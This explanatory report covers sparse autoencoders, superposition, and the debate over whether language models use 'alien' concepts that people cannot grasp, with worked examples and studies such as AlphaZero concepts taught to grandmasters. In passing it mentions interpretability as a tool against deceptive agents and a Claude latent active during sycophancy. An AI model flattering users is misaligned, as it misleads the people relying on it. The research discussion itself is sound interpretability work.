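# What sparse autoencoder features reveal about alien concepts in language models

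## How a sparse autoencoder finds features in a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into many separate units. A language model, such as the one behind Claude or ChatGPT, predicts the next piece of a text. Training, rather than a programmer, determines its inner workings by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the predictions are good. The result is a long series of arithmetic operations with no labels. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what those operations do, began using sparse autoencoders widely in 2023 because many of the units respond to recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code.

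That success raised the question of whether language models sort the world much as people do or rely on alien concepts, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. The answer matters in practice. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) lists detecting hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents among the hoped-for uses of this research. Both become harder if the relevant parts of a model correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

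### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, does some further calculation, and adds its results to the list it received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual-stream activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model used in much of the later work, has 26 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 2,600 activations, one for each token after each layer.

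A list of two numbers describes an arrow on a sheet of paper, with a length and a direction. In the same way, a list of 512 numbers describes an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same geometry applies. Directions in such spaces often carry meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen".

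The linear representation hypothesis extends this to all of a model's activity. It holds that each feature, or property the model represents, has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The hypothesis concerns only how features are stored. The model may need a complicated calculation to work out that a sentence is sarcastic, but it then stores the result in the activation as a certain amount of one direction.

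### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is one entry in an activation, at a point where the model applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, so it corresponds to one axis of the space. Looking for features in single neurons mostly fails in language models, though it sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. Polysemantic neurons are common. According to a LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write a short explanation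 capturing more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, under 2%. GPT-4's limits as an explainer may account for some of that failure, but hardly all of it.

Superposition is the leading proposed explanation for why a single neuron takes part in many features. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions that are exactly at right angles, but for far more that are nearly so. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which causes some interference. The features then share neurons.

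Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two features.

Rarity matters because features interfere with each other. Suppose the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is 0.31, even though neither of those features is present. The network can remove a false reading this small by subtracting a constant and setting anything below zero to zero. This correction fails when two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, because each reads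 only 0.19 while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. If features seldom occur together, these errors are rare enough that storing the extra features is worthwhile.

How far this carries over to real language models is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear". A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that some researchers accept only a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which only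 some features are directions.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If features are overlapping directions, we have to find them without knowing in advance what any of them represents. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by reconstructing each activation from a few latents out of a very large set. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder with a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies from token to token.

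The encoder, the first part of the autoencoder, computes a provisional score for each latent by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and adding a constant. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, the encoder computed 4,096 scores from 512 numbers, and other encoders may compute many more from the same number of inputs.

An activation function then decides which latents count as active. Early sparse autoencoders used ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a problem with this. Suppose a latent scores 3 when its feature is present and 0.4, because of interference, when it is absent. ReLU keeps both scores. Lowering every score by 0.5 removes the false positive but also reduces the correct score to 2.5. The paper's solution, JumpReLU, gives each latent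 its own threshold and sets only the scores below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the 0.4 becomes zero and the 3 stays the same. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied a cruder rule, TopK, to language models. TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token, with k perhaps 32 or 128, and sets the rest to zero.

The decoder puts the activation back together. It multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

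x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, each d is a latent's direction, and each f is that latent's strength, which is zero for all but a few latents. The reconstruction error is x − x̂.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible over billions of tokens. For a JumpReLU sparse autoencoder the loss is

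‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for each active latent, and the constant λ sets its size. The two terms conflict because more active latents allow a closer reconstruction. A TopK sparse autoencoder has no such penalty, because the limit of k active latents already enforces sparsity, and its main loss is the squared error alone. The early ReLU versions penalized the total strength of the latents instead of their number, which also pushed all strengths below their proper values during training.

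Recovering 4,096 strengths from 512 numbers is generally impossible, because infinitely many combinations fit equally well. Sparsity makes it feasible by allowing only a few of the strengths to be nonzero.

This loss doesn't refer to people, words or meaning, and researchers don't supply a list of concepts to look for. If a latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, it isn't because someone chose the bridge as a target. This is why latents that people can name count as evidence about the model. But the method assumes that features are directions and that few are present at once, and it returns latents whether or not those assumptions hold. Gao and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with an unlimited number of latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent. It would achieve an excellent loss without finding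 any structure.

### Latents and features

Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns and "feature" for the properties that the language model is supposed to represent. Much of the literature, including the two founding papers of 2023, uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about the autoencoder for a fact about the language model. A latent may match one feature, cover part of one or blend several, and the model may have features that no latent captures.

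A decomposition method can also extract more information than the model uses. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues preferred the sparse autoencoder to more powerful methods. A stronger method might recover information that is present in an activation but that the model can't read out, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles the model's own layers in structure and so should have similar limits. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

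### The fraction of variance unexplained

No sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations exactly, and researchers usually measure the error as the fraction of variance unexplained. Suppose that a model's activations average to zero, and that one activation consists of 3 units along the direction of one latent, 2 units along the direction of a second latent at right angles to the first, and a remainder at right angles to both whose squared length is 3.25. By Pythagoras's theorem, the activation's squared length is 9 + 4 + 3.25 = 16.25. If the sparse autoencoder gets the two strengths exactly right, its error is the remainder, and the unexplained share is 3.25 / 16.25, or 20%.

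If the encoder underestimates both strengths by half a unit, reporting 2.5 and 1.5, the squared error grows by 0.25 for each and the share rises to 3.75 / 16.25, about 23%. So the measure includes error from directions that have no latent and error from strengths that the encoder misjudges.

The measure used in practice averages over many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues divide the mean squared reconstruction error by the error that would result from always predicting the average activation. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) divides the variance of x − x̂ by the variance of x, which gives the same result when the errors average to zero. Values can vary widely within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 0.06 at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.53 at layer 22, for sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents,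 of which roughly 100 are active per token.

The measure is purely geometric and, as Lieberum and colleagues note, does not account for how the error affects the model's predictions. A small part of an activation can affect the output more than a large part, so a figure of 20% does not mean that a fifth of the model's knowledge is missing.

### Interventions

A latent that is active whenever a text mentions bridges might still have no effect on what the model writes next. Researchers test this by changing an activation and observing what the model then does. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) split each activation of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, into the reconstruction and the error, fixed one latent's strength at a chosen value, added the unchanged error back, and let the remaining layers run. In the example above, removing the second latent would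 take away its 2 units and leave the 3 units and the remainder as they were. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal strength, the model described itself as the bridge. Setting a latent for code errors to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code, while a negative value made it give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Cunningham and colleagues instead took a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, replaced the strengths of selected latents with those from a version about Vanessa, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the second version. Results like these are better evidence than a list of matching texts because they show that a direction affects behaviour as its name suggests. However, Templeton and colleagues usually had to push latents beyond the range seen in ordinary text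 to get interesting effects, and at around a hundred times the normal maximum the model produced nonsense. An effect at ten times the maximum proves that a direction can steer the model, but does not quite prove that the model ordinarily uses it.

### From 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders are based on sparse dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field were applying to vision in the 1990s. Papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues made sparse autoencoders widely known in the autumn of 2023, both reporting latents that were much easier to name than neurons. Over the next year, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on GPT-4, and Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in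 *Position*, recount that simpler methods then did better in two large evaluations, at detecting a concept chosen in advance and at steering a model towards one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that the tool's strength is finding concepts that a researcher did not know to look for, though these may be familiar once found. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, covered the newer Gemma 3 models and added two relatives of the sparse autoencoder: transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside a layer instead of rebuilding an activation, and crosscoders, which span several layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. By then researchers also had methods that describe activations directly in sentences, such as the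 Activation Oracles listed under December 2025 in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's research posts.

A person or another language model can very often look at the texts on which a latent is active and say what those texts have in common. This observation first drew attention to the method, and it still holds. If most latents can be named this way, does the model think in human concepts?

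## What makes a concept alien

Whether a model thinks in human concepts depends on what counts as a non-human concept. People call AI "alien" in at least five senses, only one of which is relevant to this question. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how these senses differ.

### Five uses of the word

Superhuman ability can rest on familiar ideas. A calculator multiplies faster than any person, by a method a schoolchild could follow on paper. Even so, some people call an AI system alien because of what it can do. Pierucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" because its origin is unlike that of biological minds and its abilities can't be ranked against human ones on a single scale.

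Goals can also be alien, in the sense that no person would share them. A machine that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have a bizarre goal, but people would still understand the concept of a paperclip. Similarly, people can understand ideas that nobody happened to have before. Artiles and colleagues use the phrase "alien space of science" for research directions that make sense but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Once somebody writes down such a hypothesis, scientists can understand and test it.

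A concept is even less alien when the only thing missing is a word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*) where English has only "blue", but an English speaker can learn the difference from a single sentence.

In this report, "alien" describes a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues call this a xeno-representation. A model could have many of them without being very intelligent, or surpass everyone at every task without having any.

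Opacity is different from all five. Something is opaque when people don't yet understand it, whatever the reason. Egyptian hieroglyphs were opaque for well over a thousand years, but after Champollion deciphered them in the 1820s, they turned out to concern familiar subjects such as kings, gods and offerings of bread. A latent that nobody can name might likewise capture a familiar feature that the example texts don't make clear. It might also blend two familiar features, be an accident of how the sparse autoencoder was trained, or capture an alien concept.

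A representation can be opaque without being alien. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%, and the paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop in accuracy means that the method recovers less about those particular concepts, but it doesn't show what the deeper layers represent instead. Because the network must end by choosing a move, its deeper layers may no longer need control of the centre and may be comparing moves, as human players also do.

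### Model space and human space

Pierucci and colleagues put their definition in terms of sets. Let M contain all the distinctions that one particular model represents and uses. Let H be the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The alien concepts are whatever remains:

X = M \ H

M excludes human concepts that the model lacks. It also excludes arbitrary patterns, because a structure inside the model counts as a representation only if it varies systematically with some regularity across contexts and reproducibly affects the model's computation.

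The account also separates identifying a representation from interpreting it. To identify one, researchers must locate it, reproduce the conditions that activate it, and intervene on it with stable effects. To interpret it, they must say in human terms what it distinguishes. Researchers could therefore know when an alien concept is active and how it changes the model's behaviour, yet be unable to say what it means. Similarly, geneticists have often traced a disease to one stretch of a chromosome years before anybody knew what the gene there did.

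The paper describes alien concepts in two ways. In one place, an alien concept is a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Much depends on the word "adequate", which the paper never defines. Elsewhere, the paper contrasts alien concepts with cases that don't require a concept people are "incapable of representing". This second claim is far stronger, since people lack many concepts that they could acquire.

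*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) defines a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had a rich set of hunting concepts that nobody understands today. If this definition is right, the boundary between H and X moves as people learn and forget, and a concept that is alien in 2026 could be ordinary by 2040. Pierucci and colleagues seem to accept this, because their programme aims at partial translation and, where possible, eventual understanding. Experiments could support only the weaker claim, that people lack a concept now, any time soon, because no experiment can rule out everything people might one day learn.

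Freiesleben also gives concepts two roles, which can be used to judge whether a concept is adequate. In their abstractional role, concepts sort things, so someone who has the concept of a metro can tell, fairly reliably, that Munich's and London's systems are both metros. In their functional role, they let us do things. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. By analogy, people have an adequate concept for one of a model's distinctions if they can tell which new cases fall under it and what the model will do as a result, even if they can't express it briefly or elegantly.

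*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses "machine-specific" for a concept that may lack a natural human description but still forms a coherent, reusable unit of information in the network. This category is wider than X because a concept without a natural description can still have an adequate one. The review says the search for such concepts "remains underexplored".

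### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues back up the possibility of alien concepts with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. Its premises are these:

1. At any point in its calculation, a model is in some state, which is a list of numbers. Call the set of all possible states Z.
2. A property of states is any subset of Z. "The model is representing Paris" picks out one subset, and so would a choice made by tossing a coin for each state.
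3. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether words, formulas or computer code, and it picks out at most one property.
4. Z is infinite.

It follows, by a proof of Georg Cantor's, that some properties have no description. We can list all the descriptions by length and then alphabetically, and assign a different state to each one. We then build a set that includes each assigned state only if the matching description excludes it. This set differs from the set each description picks out by at least one state, so no description on the list describes it.

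I think this tells us very little about language models. Pierucci and colleagues concede that most subsets of Z are arbitrary groupings that no model uses.

 

The difficulty goes deeper than that concession, because everything a model does use lies on the describable side. A trained model is a computer program with a finite list of weights, and premise 3 counts code as description. If a later layer treats two groups of states differently, the program and its weights describe the difference exactly. Writing D for the describable properties and P(Z) for all properties, the sets nest like this:

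H ⊆ M ⊆ D ⊂ P(Z)

Cantor's proof establishes a gap between D and P(Z), but it doesn't establish the disputed gap between H and M. The same reasoning would apply to a mercury thermometer if we assume its column can stand at infinitely many heights, yet nobody concludes from this that thermometers have alien concepts.

Premise 4 is false of real models in any case, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, because computers store numbers to a limited precision. With N possible states there are only 2^N properties, and the argument becomes one about how long their descriptions are. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 numbers. At 16 bits each, an activation has at most 2^8192 possible states. Singling out an arbitrary property of those states takes about 2^8192 bits, a number with 2,467 digits. The model's roughly 70 million weights take up about 1.1 billion bits at the same precision. Any property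 that the model computes from its activation therefore has a description of about that length, plus a short program to run the model. Nearly all of the 2^N properties have no description that short, so the model can't compute them any more than we can.

A billion bits of weights is too long a description for any person to take in. The remaining, much more modest question is whether people can find a shorter one that still sorts new cases and predicts the model's behaviour. For some distinctions, they may not be able to. Counting can't settle whether trained models have such distinctions, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that this is an empirical matter.

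### Tests for a candidate

One proposal for finding alien concepts empirically is to look for internal structures that meet three conditions. First, researchers can find the structure reproducibly across a defined set of contexts. Second, intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour. Third, the structure is stable, but available interpretation methods give only a weak or unstable account of it.

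The condition on interventions has a standard form. Let Z_ξ be the internal variable under study and Y some measurable result, such as which tool the model chooses. Then the test is whether

P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the variable by hand instead of waiting for it to take that value. Almost any large push disturbs a model, so Pierucci and colleagues call for comparisons with random directions of matched size, and for a fixed procedure tested on fresh data. Y need not be anything sensible. Their example is the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter a.

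These conditions are reasonable, but a mixture of familiar concepts can meet all of them. The neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text is an example. Researchers can find it every time, changing it could well change the model's predictions, and no single label fits it. Pierucci and colleagues add another sign that helps with this case, which is that independent methods recover related structure. If a mixture is specific to one basis or one sparse autoencoder, another method should separate it into its parts.

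Even with extra controls, meeting the condition about labels is only evidence of opacity, because a weak or unstable label may come from a poor labeller. A candidate remains opaque however many explanations fail, and a single good one rules it out. Trying to teach people the distinction would give stronger evidence. If experts studied hundreds of examples with feedback and still could not sort new ones, while the model sorted them reliably and used the result, it would begin to look reasonable to call the distinction alien.

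Nobody has yet produced an example of an alien concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* proposes a programme to search for them but reports no confirmed finds. The possible alien concepts it lists, such as "syntactic braid" and "latent attractor", are all hypothetical.

### Mermaids, midpoints and long lists

People can freely combine familiar concepts into new ones, so novelty alone does not show that a concept is alien. The concept of a mermaid, for example, is not alien, even though nobody has met one, because people understand women, fish and the idea of joining them.

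Pierucci and colleagues contrast the mermaid with the midpoint between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If z_A and z_B are a model's activations for love and the theorem, the midpoint is ½z_A + ½z_B, and no human concept seems to correspond to it. Any two vectors have a midpoint, however. They note that the point is of interest only if it has some role in the model, for instance if later computation responds to it in a consistent way.

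One item in the paper's catalogue, the "echoid", arguably doesn't belong there. Activating it would make words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. That would be an odd thing for a model to represent, but according to the paper, people could describe it completely, so it belongs in H by the paper's own definition.

A latent is harder to classify when people can only describe it with a long list. Suppose that a latent is active on citations, Korean text, HTTP requests and forty other familiar things. If the list correctly predicts when the latent will be active on new text, it is an adequate description, though a clumsy one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* might well class the latent as machine-specific, since the description is hardly natural. If every new batch of text adds items to the list, the list only records past cases, and people don't yet know what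 the latent responds to. The items may have something in common that people have missed, something that people have no concept for, or nothing at all.

How later layers use the grouping also matters. If they treat all forty-three things alike, the grouping is part of how the model works, but if they treat Korean text and citations quite differently, it may exist only in the autoencoder's latent, in which case the list describes the autoencoder rather than the model.

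### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The closest thing to an actual test comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had learned anything that the best human players didn't know, and whether those players could learn it. They too distinguished what the machine represents from what humans represent, but they defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught, which excludes unteachable concepts from the start.

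Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero selects with a weaker line that its search explored but did not select. It then looks for a direction in the network's activations along which the selected line consistently scores higher. Each such direction is a candidate concept, which the researchers tested for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether it then played more like AlphaZero in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they kept only directions that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

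Four grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages seem to be based on few puzzles. They are consistent with rounds of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. Together, the players would have gone from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. Some of the improvement could come from practice with the format. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the learning failed.

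These concepts may once have been alien. One grandmaster solved none of the first puzzles, and if the novelty filter worked, strong players were not using the concepts. If the definition is read as time-bound, a concept could have been alien at the start of the study and human by the end.

But the grandmasters needed only a few dozen puzzles, which suggests that they already had most of the component concepts. Schut and colleagues also found links between the new concepts and ones that chess players already know. So the new concepts look more like mermaids, or like scientific ideas that nobody happened to have, than like distinctions beyond the human repertoire. Choosing the right move more often shows that the players could use the concepts, but it isn't clear that they could have explained them, and Freiesleben's definition also requires being able to communicate about a concept.

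The discarded 97.6% may not be a good place to look for truly alien concepts. They failed to transfer to another neural network, so the problem was not specific to humans, and many may have been noise.

### Reasons to expect human concepts

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote using human concepts. A model predicts the next word of a murder mystery better if it can keep track of suspects, motives and alibis. Later training on human instructions and preferences also pushes models toward human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept all this and expect a large overlap between model and human concepts.

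If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, even systems not trained on text would share concepts with humans. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) observes that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. A litre of air contains an immense number of molecules, but for most purposes at a distance only a few quantities matter, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that the world is full of such compact summaries, that human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same ones. If so, Wentworth argues, aligning AI becomes dramatically simpler.

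This claim has a stronger and a weaker version. The 2021 post equates the summaries with the concepts that people typically use, which leaves little room for high-level alien concepts. In later slides, Wentworth says that *most human concepts* work this way and that many kinds of system converge on approximately the same ones. This weaker version predicts that models will share most of our concepts, but it allows for natural summaries that people have missed, so H would be large and X might still not be empty.

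AlphaZero offers some support for this. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, an earlier study found that the network first learned the value of the pieces and then, in a short burst, basic opening knowledge. It had no human games to copy, so it must have learned these concepts from the game itself. Still, chess is a very small domain with fixed rules, and the researchers were checking for concepts they already had.

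A reader commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objects that languages, cultures and even academic fields categorize things differently, although the people in them have nearly identical brains. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, but less against an approximate one, since people routinely learn each other's languages and fields. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes them, so the first could be true even if the second is false.

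### Reasons to expect others

Training rewards a language model for good predictions, not for being intelligible. Text contains many regularities that its writers never noticed. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one, a stable relation among a style of argument, a pattern of pronouns, a sequence of grammatical dependencies and a scattering of rare words. People have had no reason to form a concept for such a relation because they don't spend their lives predicting the next token, but a model might form one. The architecture allows this, since neural networks can approximate a very broad range of functions, most of which have no meaning for us.

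This pressure has real effects on image classifiers. Adding noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Freiesleben draws on work by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that some of the features behind such mistakes predict well in ordinary pictures. One example is a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts sweaters well even though people don't rely on it. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

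This is good evidence that networks use distinctions that people don't. It doesn't show that those distinctions are alien concepts, because people can easily understand "a texture typical of sweaters". Freiesleben notes that it is an open question whether people can, in principle, understand the rest of these features. The evidence also comes from image classifiers, which, unlike language models, don't learn from human prose.

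*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports the view, from a review by Bereska and Gavves, that there is no principled reason why humans should be able to interpret the features a sparse autoencoder finds, and that these features may become less interpretable as models grow. The paper notes that this view conflicts with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would supply such a reason. For language models, the arguments on the two sides are largely compatible. Human text gives strong grounds for expecting H to be big, and the training objective gives weaker grounds for expecting X to contain something, but neither shows how large H or X is.

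### Whether a feature is a concept at all

The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that every feature is a concept, familiar or alien. His paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. This latent may mark a trait of the model's behaviour rather than a concept the model is using, just as a person can flatter the boss without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept. Other latents may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. Still others may carry information that is useful to the network but hard to interpret.

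A good human name for a latent doesn't prove that the model has the human concept. An unnamed latent isn't necessarily an alien concept either, because it may not be a concept at all. It could be internal bookkeeping, like a program's record of how much memory it has left.

Concepts are also only part of a thought. Chalmers observes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the full proposition, we would not know whether the system believes it, wants it or is only supposing it. A model could therefore have only familiar concepts but combine them in strange ways, or take strange attitudes towards the resulting propositions. Chalmers allows that some of an AI system's propositions may not be expressible in our language, and suggests that people might need new notation to capture them, perhaps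 imperfectly.

Philosophical theories of mental content could help us tell what a latent stands for. Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence they draw on, information and use. Going by information, a state represents cats if it tends to occur when there are cats. Going by use, it represents cats if it leads the system to do cat-related things, such as talking about them. Many theories now combine the two, because information works poorly for abstractions like democracy and use often leaves several interpretations open.

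Freiesleben proposes similar criteria for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. He finds that the evidence often meets the first requirement far better than the second. In one well-known study of image networks, up to 37 units in a single network matched the concept "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units usually had a small effect. Accuracy on the affected class fell by around 8% on average, though it fell by 50% in one extreme case. The matching in the first study was also loose, since a unit counted as detecting a concept if the region where it was active and the region that people had marked overlapped by as little as 4% of their combined area.

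Ronge and colleagues apply both requirements to sparse autoencoders. In their view, a latent tracks a human concept only if it is reliably active when the concept appears in the input and manipulating it changes the corresponding concept in the output. Most latent names come from automated interpretation, which works from the texts on which a latent is active and so provides evidence about the first requirement but not the second.

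## How many features people can name

People can suggest a name for most latents after reading the texts that activate them. Far fewer of these names let people accurately predict activity on new text. The share of latents counted as nameable therefore depends on the test, and some tests have become much stricter since 2023.

### Ratings by people

The simplest test is to show a person the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask what they have in common. If every excerpt mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the person can answer in seconds. But Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if we look only at their strongest activations. A neuron that responded strongly to Korean text and weakly to academic citations would seem to respond only to Korean text.

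To avoid this, they divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and took example texts from all of them. One author, Adam Jermyn, scored the examples without knowing whether each unit was a latent or a neuron. He first formed an explanation from the texts and the next tokens the unit made more likely. He then scored his confidence in the explanation (up to 3 points), how well the active tokens fitted it (up to 5), how well the predicted tokens fitted it (up to 3) and how specific it was (up to 3).

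Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons in a small one-layer model. The median score for latents was 12 out of 14, meaning he had a confident, specific explanation that fitted the evidence. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not even guess what the neuron might represent.

The gap is very large, but it comes from a small sample judged by one person, who helped develop the method. Bricken and colleagues also removed 11% of the 4,096 latents before the rating. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. They report that almost none of the very rarely active latents made sense, and suspect that they are artifacts of training the sparse autoencoder. If so, these latents are opaque because they represent nothing, so they are not evidence of alien concepts.

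### Automated interpretation step by step

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers have handed most of the work to language models. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked.
2. Ask a language model, the explainer, to write a short label for whatever the texts share.
3. Give the label and some unseen texts to a language model acting as scorer, and ask it to predict where the latent is active. The scorer doesn't see the true activity.
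4. Compare the predictions with the true activity and turn the result into a score.

Scoring methods vary. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. In detection, the scorer only predicts whether a whole passage activates the latent. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and the use of open models together made the process about 150 times cheaper.

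SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, has its own version, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes in detail. For each latent, the software collects 12 windows of 21 tokens around the strongest peaks, seven more from the rest of the active range, and ten at random. The scorer classifies 14 windows, and the score is the proportion it gets right. If those 14 include all ten random windows, a scorer that labelled every window inactive would get about 71% for a rarely active latent, so an accuracy of 80% would be only about nine points better.

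Bricken and colleagues used simulation, with Claude both writing the labels and scoring them. Claude made 540 token-by-token predictions for each unit and did much better for latents than for neurons. The researchers also asked Claude to use the labels to pick out the next tokens that a unit makes more likely. It chose correctly 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. This second result is valuable because the sparse autoencoder is not trained on a latent's effect on the model's output. If a label written from the input also predicts the output, the match has to come from the language model.

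Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units for each of several methods, and latents again came out ahead on average. They also printed GPT-4's labels for the first five latents in one early layer, in the arbitrary order in which the sparse autoencoder stores them:

| Label, slightly shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
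| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

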